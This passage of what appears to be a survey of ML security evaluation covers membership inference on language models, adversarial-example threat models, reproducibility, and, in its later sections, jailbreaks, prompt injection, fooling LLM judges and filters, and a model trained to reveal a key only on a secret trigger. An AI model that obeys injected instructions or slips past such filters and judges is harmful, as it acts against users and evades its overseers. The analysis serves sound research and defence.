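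| Attack | AUC, Pythia models | AUC, OLMo | True positives at 1% false positives, Pythia models | True positives at 1% false positives, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.506–0.513 | 0.505 | 0.6–0.7% | 1.0% |
| Min-k% | 0.489–0.502 | 0.504 | 0.6–1.2% | 1.3% |
| Min-k%++ | 0.489–0.499 | 0.490 | 1.1–1.4% | 0.9% |
| Zlib | 0.499–0.500 | 0.499 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| MoPe | 0.487–0.504 | not tested | 0.6–2.5% | not tested |
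| ReCaLL | 0.487–0.498 | 0.521 | 0.6–1.0% | 1.1% |

None of the AUCs differs significantly from 0.5. MoPe found 25 of 1,000 members (2.5%), where guessing would find about 10. But this happened only on the smallest model, and one high value among 30 combinations of attack and model is weak evidence.

These results do not rule out a small leak. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the standard error of each AUC is about 0.013, so the test would often miss a true AUC of 0.52. Wang and colleagues also left out the reference attack, which performed best overall in the earlier study by Duan and colleagues. The method also requires public training data, saved checkpoints and the exact training order, which the developers of model families such as Llama and Qwen have not released.

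### Planted records

Before training a model, a developer can set up a fair test by generating random strings as canaries and flipping a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data, as in the one-run privacy audit. Only the coin flips determine which canaries are members, so a blind classifier, which has no access to the model, cannot beat random guessing in the long run.

This result is about the planted strings, though, and a random string may be much easier to memorise than a news article. The result also depends on how many times the developer inserts each string. Planted records are therefore better for detecting leakage than for estimating how exposed ordinary texts are.

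### Attacks with 128 reference models

The attacks tested so far need little compute because the attacker trains no models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) asked whether the poor results arose because the attacks were weak or because language models are hard to attack. They ran the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) using more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on a random half of a pool of web texts, which also rules out systematic differences between members and non-members.

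In the main experiment, each model trained for one epoch on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. With 128 reference models, LiRA had these AUCs:

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

A strong attack clearly beats guessing, but not by much. More reference models would hardly help, since going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results at every model size and could not fully explain the drop at 489 million parameters. With the number of training texts fixed at about 8.3 million, larger models leaked more.

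Repeating the training data increased the attack's AUC. For a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.620 after one epoch on the full dataset and 0.744 after two epochs on half of it, with the same total number of tokens. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten epochs. At very low false positive rates, however, the attack sometimes identified fewer members after more epochs.

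Even LiRA's highest-scoring predictions were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores against the 140-million-parameter model, 287 were not members. Predictions for individual texts were also unstable. For many members, LiRA's chance of identifying them was close to 50% and varied with the order of the training data and the particular target model.

These findings are consistent with those of Duan and colleagues, because the two studies measure different attackers. Duan and colleagues tested an outsider who has an existing model and at most one other to compare it with. Hayes and colleagues tested an attacker who has a large pool of the same data, knows how the developer trained the model and can train 128 more like it. Both studies found that leakage is small on average, though the stronger attacker found more.

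The target models differed too. One pass over the deduplicated Pile is about 208 billion tokens, or 1,300 tokens per parameter for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 17 for the 12-billion-parameter model. The smaller Pythia models therefore trained on far more text per parameter than the models of Hayes and colleagues, and probably memorised less of each passage.

Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks can achieve in this setting. However, they measured this bound rather than proving it, and the models they tested had at most 1 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models have.

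### Can an attack prove that a developer used a text?

Newspapers and authors have sued developers for training on their work without permission, and some researchers have proposed membership inference as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this cannot work for arbitrary text and large commercial models, because nobody can bound the false positive rate.

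Suppose a newspaper claims that a developer trained a model on one of its articles, and cites the model's low loss on that article as evidence. The evidence is convincing only if a model trained without the article would rarely have such a low loss. To measure how rarely, the newspaper would have to train the same model many times without the article. It can't do this because it does not know the rest of the training data or the training method, and it could not afford the computation. Zhang and colleagues examine three substitutes for this retraining and reject all of them.

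The newspaper could test the model on articles published after the cutoff date. Besides using articles from a different period, this test only measures one model's loss on other articles. The newspaper needs to know how often models trained without the article in question would still have a low loss on it. Suppose half of all such models had a low loss on that article, but none had a low loss on any later article. The newspaper would measure a false positive rate of zero, while the true rate would be 50%.

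Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the date problem but limits the test to a few weeks of articles. The developer may have copied the newspaper's site a year before the cutoff, in which case none of those articles would be in the training data. Stated cutoff dates can also be wrong.

Comparing an article with its unpublished drafts would not reliably show the newspaper whether a model trained on the published version, because a final version usually differs from its drafts in quality and publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because it would have learned the name from reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan sites.

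They accept three other kinds of evidence:

- **Planted strings.** Before publishing, the newspaper picks one of 1,000 random strings and hides it in the article's web page. Later it ranks all 1,000 by the model's loss. If the developer did not train on the page, the chosen string is equally likely to land at any rank, so the chance of it being among the lowest four is at most 4/1,000, or 0.4%. This holds for any model, provided that the choice of string influenced nothing else in the training data.
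- **Watermarks.** The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and has software generate text that slightly favours green ones. A model trained on such text tends to favour them too. In one example, a passage contains 28 green tokens where chance would give about 9, which has a probability of about 7 in 100 trillion.
- **Extraction.** The newspaper gets the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. If a million continuations were equally plausible and the newspaper tried ten prompts, a match by chance would have a probability of about 10 in a million. Nobody can count the plausible continuations exactly, but for a long passage the number is enormous.

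The weak results for texts that a model saw only once suggest that a planted string may have to appear on many pages before a test can detect it. A newspaper that plants 50 different strings and reports only the best result would also lose the 0.4% guarantee. Extracting a passage shows that it was in the training data, but the developer may have copied it from another site that quoted the article.

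Zhang and colleagues object to outsiders using membership inference to accuse a developer of training on particular data. They accept it for testing defences and auditing differential privacy, where researchers control the training data and can train models with and without a record. A checkpoint test also has valid non-members, but it requires a public list of the training data, and anyone with that list can look the article up.

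*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) studies how a model's owner could contest a membership claim. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. An accused developer could demonstrate this in court and argue that the attack identifies a group of similar records but not which of them the model was trained on.

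Duan and colleagues found nearly the opposite on language models. They replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with similar ones and set a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real non-members. The loss attack flagged only about 2.5% of the altered texts, although these still contained almost all the original information. The replacements may have made the texts less natural and so raised their loss. In both cases, the attack's result did not reliably show whether the model had learned the content.

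Without an error rate for a membership inference attack, nobody can say how much weight its result deserves. This weakens one reply to Zhang and colleagues, which is that a court does not need a proof with a known error rate because it can weigh the result alongside other evidence, such as records of which pages a developer downloaded.

Another objection is that the accepted alternatives miss most training texts. Hallinan and colleagues point out that tests based on reproducing a text identify only the members that a model can reproduce closely. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 members among LiRA's highest-scoring texts by giving the model the first 50 tokens of each. Even for the easiest one, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens. A failed extraction therefore does not show that a developer left the text out of training.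 For articles that are already online, however, extraction is the only one of the three alternatives still available, because planted strings and watermarks have to be in the text before the developer collects it.

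## Choosing between a tractable threat model and a realistic one

Under the hospital's evasion threat model, the dishonest clinic can change each pixel by at most 8/255, so two teams can run the same experiment and compare their results. But the clinic wants to bill for pneumonia, and it doesn't have to keep its changes small. It could lighten part of a lung, since pneumonia shows up as a pale area, or send a sick patient's X-ray. A test that allowed all this would be closer to the fraud the hospital fears, but its results would depend on which tricks the testers thought of. A second team might therefore get different results for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

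### Which attackers need tiny changes?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for real attackers who have to keep their changes too small to notice. They sorted attackers by what each may submit and tried to match each kind to a real product or service. Well over fifty papers on defences had used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may change it by at most a fixed amount under some norm. Many cited security as their reason.

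| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can see | None found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright detector |
| Any input that looks genuine to people | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Any input that carries certain content | Spam or malware |
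| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Viewers of an illegal stream will put up with cropping or a thick border, so its operator has no reason to be subtle. In other cases a subtle change helps because it is easier to deny or takes longer to discover. But an attacker who fails with a subtle change can usually try an obvious one.

The papers' most common example was a stop sign with small alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Anyone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down without knowing any machine learning. The car's designers have to handle missing signs anyway, because wind can blow signs down. The norm of a change to an image is also a poor measure of how visible the change is. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images the change is large under any of the usual norms.

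Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make a mistake. Suppose the hospital's classifier labels 900 of 1,000 clear X-rays correctly, and a defence lowers this to 870. A clinic that submits unaltered X-rays and bills for every false pneumonia label now profits from 130 errors instead of 100. Many published defences made models less secure against this attack.

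Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees with this part. He argues that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that the right balance depends on how often attackers are present. The hospital can work this out. Suppose the defence raises accuracy under attack from 40% to 55% while lowering clean accuracy from 90% to 87%. If attackers alter a share q of the X-rays, overall accuracy is

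without the defence: 90 − 50q; with the defence: 87 − 32q.

The two are equal at q = 1/6, so the defence is worthwhile only if at least one X-ray in six comes from an attacker. If a fraudulent error costs the hospital five times as much as an honest one, the break-even share falls to about 4%. In an experiment that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice.

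Defences now break even at lower attack rates, at least for small photographs. The leading CIFAR-10 defence on RobustBench loses 1.1 points of clean accuracy compared with the undefended model and gains 73.7 points under attack, so it breaks even when about 1.5% of inputs are attacked. This comparison probably overstates the defence's benefit, because its extra synthetic training images might also have helped an undefended model.

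### Evidence from real attacks

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2023) examines whether anyone outside research uses these attacks. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations. A security company then gave them data from its deep learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades.

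They also describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers block attacks that rely on volume, such as sending thousands of slightly different queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning helps most. A spammer has to get past every layer and may not know that a model is involved. Most papers attack only the model, so they leave out much of what the spammer faces.

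Query counts can also be a poor measure of the resources an attack requires. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences, and found three that gave a cost in money and none that counted people's time.

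The claim in the paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports. The phishing sample contains only pages that made the detector unsure, so it would exclude any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. An incident database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients, and that nobody can prove it yet. The title's claim is at least refutable in Herley's terms, since one documented case would contradict it.

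Other researchers apply this argument to network intrusion detection in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026). Outsiders normally cannot see the detection model's gradients or query the model. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot set each one freely. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks provide too little protection in this setting to justify their overhead.

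*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies that an attacker without gradients can try random changes, keep the best one and repeat. On this view, gradients let researchers find more quickly what a patient attacker would eventually find. The paper assumes that such an attacker would otherwise follow the same strategy, and it leaves open how many more attempts the random search would need.

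### What outsiders can reach

Which attacks are possible depends on the access that companies give third parties. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, of whom 201 answered every question. About half had models in production, and about a third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees. The questions covered whether third parties could see or change the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs.

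Each of the six attacks in the survey was possible against some respondents' systems, but few systems gave outsiders the access that the strongest attackers in the literature have. In 4.1% of cases, outsiders could access both the model and its inputs, which white-box evasion requires. Black-box evasion was possible in 34.6% of cases. In 37.3%, outsiders could submit inputs and see outputs, which membership inference requires. Most papers on poisoning assume that the attacker controls 10% to 30% of the training data, but respondents typically took either none or a large part of their data from public sources.

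Query limits showed a similar mismatch. The last two columns count published attacks by the number of queries they need.

| Queries allowed | Respondents | Black-box evasion papers | Model extraction papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – | – |
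| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on a middle range of query limits that companies seldom use. The mismatch is smaller than this suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher, which covers about 24% of respondents. An attack that needed only a few dozen queries could reach up to 44%, so research on attacks that need fewer queries would matter more in practice than research on stronger ones.

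The survey has its own limits. The researchers recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and three quarters of the respondents' companies had their headquarters in North America or Europe. The questions covered access that companies grant deliberately, which leaves out leaks and dishonest employees. The 4.1% also understates the risk from white-box methods, because an attacker can compute an adversarial example on a substitute model and transfer it to the target. Almost half of the respondents fine-tuned models from third parties, and an attacker who can get the same starting model may already have a good substitute.

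### Necessary but not sufficient

Defenders of small budgets reply, as Carlini and colleagues did, that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks too. Rando and colleagues describe robustness to small changes as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness in general, and one that lets researchers compare methods. The argument is about sets. Let S be the small changes in the test and T the changes a real attacker can make. If T contains everything in S, then

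robust accuracy under T ≤ robust accuracy under S,

because an attacker with more options can do at least as much damage.

This inference is valid only if T contains S. The condition holds for a clinic that edits image files, because it can set every pixel. But if the scanner sends its images straight to the hospital, and the clinic can change only the patient's position and the exposure, then the clinic cannot choose the 50,176 pixel values separately. A failure under S is then little evidence of what the clinic could achieve. The same applies to an attacker who cannot set the features of network traffic one by one.

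Even where the condition holds, progress on the narrow test may not carry over. If a defence raises robust accuracy under S from 40% to 55%, the upper bound on robust accuracy under T rises too, but the actual accuracy under T could be zero both before and after.

Mądry and colleagues had trained a classifier of handwritten digits to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues left the digit alone and changed only the background, by as much as they liked. People could still read every digit, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. An attacker could also fool it by drawing a random line across the image, typically in only six attempts. These changes were far outside the limit, so they do not refute the defence's claim, but they show that it offered no protection against an attacker who only has to keep the digit readable.

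The small-change test is still useful for showing that a model is weak, but it has been a poor guide to whether a model is becoming safer. In the fog test on CIFAR-10, three models with adversarial training did far worse than an undefended one, and Schwinn and colleagues cite work in which defences against small changes failed against simple shifts of colour. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the small-change test intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solutions would generalise. So far the best solutions have trained directly on the test and have not generalised.

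### Harder problems with language models

Research on language models has largely dropped the small perturbation budget. The best-known attacks are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues argued that such problems were getting harder to solve and evaluate. Their paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning under a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

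Success is harder to define in realistic threat models. An image classifier has one task, and a wrong label is easy to recognise. "Harmful" text has no formal definition, and people without special training struggle to tell whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. Unlearning, which means removing something from a trained model, originally had an exact goal, which was to make the model indistinguishable from one that had never trained on the removed record. Researchers now also try to remove whole topics, such as dangerous biology, while keeping related harmless knowledge, and they have no formal definition of success for this.

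Some attack goals are still easy to check. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, for example to make it send an email without permission. Researchers can then check whether the email was sent. But the test needs a realistic system with working tools, which takes a lot of work to build.

Jailbreaks have no natural limit on the attacker's inputs. In image research, the correct answer depends on the input. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack, so researchers had to limit attackers to changes that preserve the correct answer. In a jailbreak, the model should never produce the forbidden text, so any input that elicits it counts, even a request to repeat harmful text the attacker already has. Many studies also let the attacker retrain the model, which would be pointless for an image classifier because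 anyone can train a model to be inaccurate.

If an attack on an image classifier fails even with an unlimited budget, the attack must be faulty, which gives researchers a useful check. The check doesn't work for language models because, as Schwinn and colleagues point out, automated attacks on them often fail even with no limit and no defence. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker cannot take small steps along a gradient as with pixels, and skilled people still find weaknesses that automated searches miss. A failed automated attack is therefore even weaker evidence of safety for language models than for image classifiers.

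### Automated judges

Early studies searched a model's answers for set phrases, but most studies now use another language model as the judge. These judges can be inaccurate or change between studies. Rando and colleagues also point out that many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless, and that an attacker can fool the judge.

Even a fairly accurate judge can obscure real changes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. It flags 18 + 98 = 116 answers, or 11.6%, when the true rate is 2%. If a defence then halves the number of harmful answers to 10, the judge flags 9 + 99 = 108, so the reported rate falls by only 7%.

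The judge can also miss the same harmful answers as the defence, since many defences use another language model to filter a model's answers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the filter and the judge both detect the same 160. The filter removes those 160, the judge flags none of the rest, and the defence gets a perfect score while 40 harmful answers reach the user. A judge with the same 80% detection rate, but with errors independent of the filter's, would have caught about 32 of the 40.

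A study that uses an automated judge should have people label a random sample of the answers and report the judge's false positive and false negative rates. It should also test how the defence affects ordinary requests, since a model that refuses everything is safe but useless.

### Two reasons to do the research

Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for research on attacks and defences, and want each paper to state which one motivates it. The first is to reveal a real vulnerability. If the danger is clear and immediate, showing that a model can be manipulated is worthwhile even when nobody can measure "harmfulness" precisely. The second is scientific understanding, for which they recommend studying narrow, formal problems.

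They also set out four views opposed to their own:

- The field is finally working on the right problem. Small perturbations were always a stand-in, and researchers could have set similar limits for text but chose to study real attackers instead.
- Jailbreaks may be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a model never needs to produce the forbidden text. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge has many forms, and that an attacker can split one harmful request into several harmless ones.
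- Layers of filters and some secrecy may make failures rare enough. They agree that this has protected users, but object that it also stops outsiders from testing the system properly.
- Newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true on average, but see little improvement in the worst case.

The third view is the most persuasive for someone running a service. Facebook's spam detector works this way, and its operators can count how much spam gets through. They need to know how often the system fails against the attackers they have, and they can measure that even if they can't measure the worst case. This failure rate is a poor measure for rare and very serious harms, where one successful attack may be too many. Outsiders also can't check it without the company's data.

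If researchers could have set limits for text, as the first view implies, the shift to language models did not by itself make the problems unmeasurable. Researchers chose problems without such limits and could choose differently.

### A model that keeps a secret

Schwinn and colleagues argue that most tests of language models mix up what the model should refuse with whether an attacker can overcome the refusal. For example, a benchmark may count copying a copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. The score then reflects a design choice as well as a weakness. To make the problem measurable, they suggest testing one kind of harm at a time, starting with kinds that a simple program can detect, such as slurs.

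Their most specific proposal removes harm from the test altogether. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer fine-tunes a model to withhold a key, such as a random string, unless the input contains a secret trigger.
2. The attacker, who does not know the trigger, searches for an input that makes the model reveal the key.
3. A program checks whether the key appears in the output.

The test needs no judge, and everyone will agree on the result. It also restores a check that was lost with language models, because the developer knows that at least one successful input exists, so an attack that fails must have missed it. A guess at a random six-digit key has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies could release such models with protections like those in their products, which academics can't otherwise imitate.

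The test measures how good a search method is, but a good result would not show that the method can extract dangerous information from a commercial model. The test uses a model trained to guard one string, whereas harmful knowledge in a commercial model may be spread through the whole model and can be worded in many ways.

Schwinn and colleagues raise several objections to their own position. A real attacker has to get past filters and monitoring as well as the model, so success on simplified tasks could create false confidence. People have defeated leading models with simple rewordings that automated attacks had not found, which suggests someone has to study the full problem. Many future threats will come from uses that nobody has yet defined. Models also change so fast that a solution to a small problem may soon be obsolete, and work on open models may only repeat what companies already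 know. Text may also give defenders an advantage that images did not, because a filter can examine the meaning of a request or an answer.

They presented their proposal as a complement to realistic studies, which answers part of the first objection. They also promised to review their arguments a year or more after publication and invited critics to take part. One prediction was that outsiders would seldom re-test defences for language models, because doing so takes so much computation and human effort.

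### What a fixed test set measures

At least one large re-test has appeared since then. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve recent language-model defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, which Nasr and colleagues blame on the use of fixed sets of known attacks or weak automated attacks.

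A fixed set of attacks is easy to share, and two teams that use it will get comparable figures. But a defence can learn to block those inputs without fixing the underlying weakness. If it stops 198 of 200 known attacks, the attack success rate is 1%, and a confidence interval around that figure applies only to attacks drawn from the same source. The next attacker will see the defence first and then look for an input that gets past it.

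AutoAttack, the standard test for image classifiers, uses a fixed procedure to search for new adversarial examples against each model. A fixed list of prompts involves no such search, but developers can still use it to check that an update has not undone earlier fixes, just as programmers retest for known bugs.

### Matching the threat model to the purpose

The right threat model depends on what the study is for, and so does the claim it can support.

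| Purpose | Suitable threat model | What a result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare defences or learn why models fail | Small changes under a fixed norm, with full knowledge of the model | An upper limit on robust accuracy at this budget, and a comparison under the same attacks | Whether the defence helps against other changes |
| Warn about a product | Anything a real attacker can send, against the whole system | The attack worked on this version on this date | How often attackers would succeed, and whether rival products are safer |
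| Decide whether to pay for a defence | The access, time and money that likely attackers have | The defence raises their costs or reduces losses, given a stated share of attacks | Safety against better-equipped attackers |
| Improve search methods for language models | A model that withholds a key | How often the method finds an input known to exist | Whether it can extract harmful content elsewhere |
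| Measure one kind of harmful answer | Stated attacks, with a judge checked against people | The rate of that harm under those attacks, given the judge's error rates | Other harms, and the worst case |
| Check an update | A fixed list of known attacks | The known attacks still fail | Resistance to new attacks |

A paper can overclaim when it takes its motivation from one threat model and its experiment from another. If the introduction is about self-driving cars and the experiment limits the change to each pixel to 8/255, the results support only a claim about pixel changes within that limit. A defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge can still be worth having, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue, because such attackers are more common. Its developers should state this limitation and test the defence against such attackers, without calling it robust in general.

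The hospital needs to know whether its classifier is weak and whether the clinic could exploit that weakness. The small-change test comes first because it is easy to run and repeat. If the clinic can edit image files, a robust accuracy of at most 40% already shows that the classifier cannot be trusted on its own, and a more realistic test could only lower the figure. If a later model scores 90%, the hospital will also need the realistic test.

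The hospital can make that test fairly repeatable by fixing the effort instead of the size of the change. It could give three radiographers 50 clear X-rays, editing software and one day each, and ask them to get a "pneumonia" label without making the image look suspicious to a colleague. It would then report how many times each person succeeded, how long they spent and which changes worked. Another hospital could repeat this, although its staff might be more or less skilled. If the radiographers succeed on 30 X-rays, they have proved a weakness that the clinic could use, but if they fail on all 50, the hospital can claim only that three people with these tools did not find one in a day.

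## Releasing a result and repeating someone else's

Suppose the hospital reports that its classifier's robust accuracy is at most 40%, and a second team wants to check this. The team could run the hospital's code on the hospital's X-rays and see whether it also gets about 40%. This tests reproducibility, which means getting consistent results from the same data, code and computing environment. Or the team could collect new X-rays, train its own classifier and write its own attack. This tests replicability, which means confirming a finding with new data or methods. Generalisability means the finding also holds under other conditions, such as for CT scans.

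Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) adopt these definitions from the US National Academies in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*. They add that a single replication can neither prove nor refute a finding, because new data always differ by chance. A failed reproduction usually has a more specific cause, such as a missing file or a different software version.

A successful reproduction shows only that the code produces the reported figure. Anyone who reran the released code of Backpropagation Clipping, for example, would have repeated its mistake about the noise.

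### How often released code works

Olszewski and colleagues searched four leading security conferences from 2013 to 2022 and found 744 papers that trained a model and reported its performance. Many use machine learning for a security task, such as detecting malware or guessing passwords, so the results cover more than research on attacks and defences.

The team first checked what each paper disclosed. It found no description of the model's settings, such as the number of layers, in 267 papers. The data were unavailable for 269 papers, 243 of which gave no reason. The team could find code for only 298 papers (40%), even after searching the authors' websites. It then tried to run all 298 artifacts, meaning the code, data and trained models released with a paper.

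| Conference | Papers | With code | Did not run | Ran and matched the paper | Ran with different results | Ran, but inputs or outputs were missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM CCS | 236 | 96 | 53 | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| IEEE S&P | 124 | 61 | 30 | 11 | 1 | 20 |
| NDSS | 152 | 49 | 30 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| USENIX Security | 232 | 92 | 53 | 21 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 744 | 298 | 166 | 59 | 11 | 66 |

At each conference the outcomes add up to one more than the number of artifacts, so some counts are slightly off. About 56% of the artifacts did not run, and 20% ran and matched the paper's claims. That 20% represents 59 papers, about 8% of all 744.

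These rates depend on how much effort the team made. It spent at most one hour setting up and debugging each artifact, and trained each model for at most ten hours, although some needed months. Only 17% of the artifacts included a trained model, so some failures may have occurred only because training stopped too early. Other choices favoured the papers. The team kept the best outcome for each artifact and accepted any result within 5% of the claimed figure. If a paper claimed 99% accuracy, a reproduced accuracy of 94.1% would pass, despite about six times as many errors. The 8% is therefore the share of papers that an outsider could confirm with modest effort, and the share of correct results may be higher or lower.

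The most common obstacle was software that had changed since publication. Many artifacts did not state which package versions they needed, and some relied on versions that the usual installer no longer offers. Others lacked data, scripts or instructions. One contained more than 70 files with no instructions for running them, and its main file did nothing because the code was commented out. Another was supposed to demonstrate a performance gain but printed only "DONE!". A third had excellent instructions but no data, and collecting the data required a $1,000 oscilloscope.

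Researchers have since run into similar problems. *On the Reproducibility of Provenance-based Intrusion Detection that uses Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce eight intrusion detection systems from the previous four years. The obstacles included incomplete code, missing datasets and unclear experimental procedures.

### Whether artifact committees help

Some conferences have an artifact evaluation committee, a group of volunteers who try to run the code of accepted papers. Submitting an artifact is usually optional. USENIX Security awards separate badges for artifacts that are available, that run, and that reproduce the paper's results. In 2022, authors submitted 114 artifacts there, and 65 earned the badge for reproducing results.

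Olszewski and colleagues tested whether more papers released code after such committees arrived in 2020. They compared the yearly shares of papers with code before 2020 with those from 2020 on, then shuffled the data 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would give a larger difference. It did so 6.8% of the time (p = 0.068), so they concluded that the difference was not statistically significant.

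This is weak evidence that committees have no effect. Only USENIX Security had one during the period, so most of the "after" group came from conferences without a committee. The test also had little power. If it shuffled whole years, there are only 120 ways to pick three years out of ten, so even the most extreme result would have p = 1/120, or about 0.008, which misses the paper's significance threshold of 0.005.

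Two smaller conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, have had committees since 2017. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu et al., 2025) compared them with two similar conferences that had none. Of the 2,009 papers it covered, on all security topics from 2013 to 2023, 579 had artifacts. Only 78 (3.9% of all the papers) had code that ran and was designed to reproduce the paper's results. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 8%, because the topics and criteria differ and the tolerance was 10% instead of 5%.

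At ACSAC, artifacts that went through the committee were more likely to run than those that did not, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval). At WiSec, the interval ran from −18 to 27 points, so the committee may have made no difference. Olszewski and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the committees work. ACSAC's committee spends a month exchanging problems and fixes with the authors, while the WiSec committee tests what it receives and reports the outcome.

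That explanation is plausible, but the two intervals overlap widely. Authors also decide whether to submit, and those with working code may be more willing to. A stronger test would be to choose at random which willing authors get the month of exchanges.

A badge also describes the artifact as it was when the committee evaluated it. In the 2023 study, the team followed the instructions for 19 artifacts from USENIX Security 2022 and agreed with the committee's badges on 15. Most disagreements came from software updates or from files that only the committee could open. In the 2025 study, about a quarter of the ACSAC and WiSec artifacts with a "reproduced" badge no longer ran.

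### Code that runs and evaluations that mislead

In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) looked for flaws that would remain even if someone reproduced an experiment exactly. They chose 30 papers from the same four conferences as examples of successful machine learning in security, and checked each for ten pitfalls. Every paper had at least three, and the papers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls found in them. Sampling bias, where the data do not represent the real problem, was the most common and affected 90% of the papers at least partly. In 73%, the model had learned from information that it would not have in practice, such as data from the future.

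They then reproduced several published systems and showed how such flaws can distort results. In one experiment, they trained a detector of malicious Android apps on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones mostly or wholly from Chinese stores. When the malicious apps came from Google's store too, the detector caught 84.6% of them, down from 96.4%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten in eleven apps were harmless. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from.

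Another system used a neural network to find vulnerable program code. A simple linear model with about one-eighteenth as many parameters found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, while the network found 81.8% at the same false positive rate. A third system, which detects attacks on a network, was tested on data from a simulated infection during which all normal traffic seemed to stop. Counting packets in each ten-second window detected 99.6% of the attack traffic at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 88.2% for the published system.

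A team that only reran the original experiments would have confirmed the published figures. Researchers found the flaws by running a simple baseline or changing the data, much as blind baselines exposed flawed non-member sets in tests of language models.

Arp and colleagues picked the 30 papers by hand, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. They also asked 135 of the papers' authors for their views, and all 49 who replied agreed that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls.

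### Pitfalls in language-model research

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) did a similar review of 72 papers on language models and security, published in 2023 and 2024 at eight security and software engineering conferences. They looked for nine pitfalls, and every paper had at least one. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that were present or likely.

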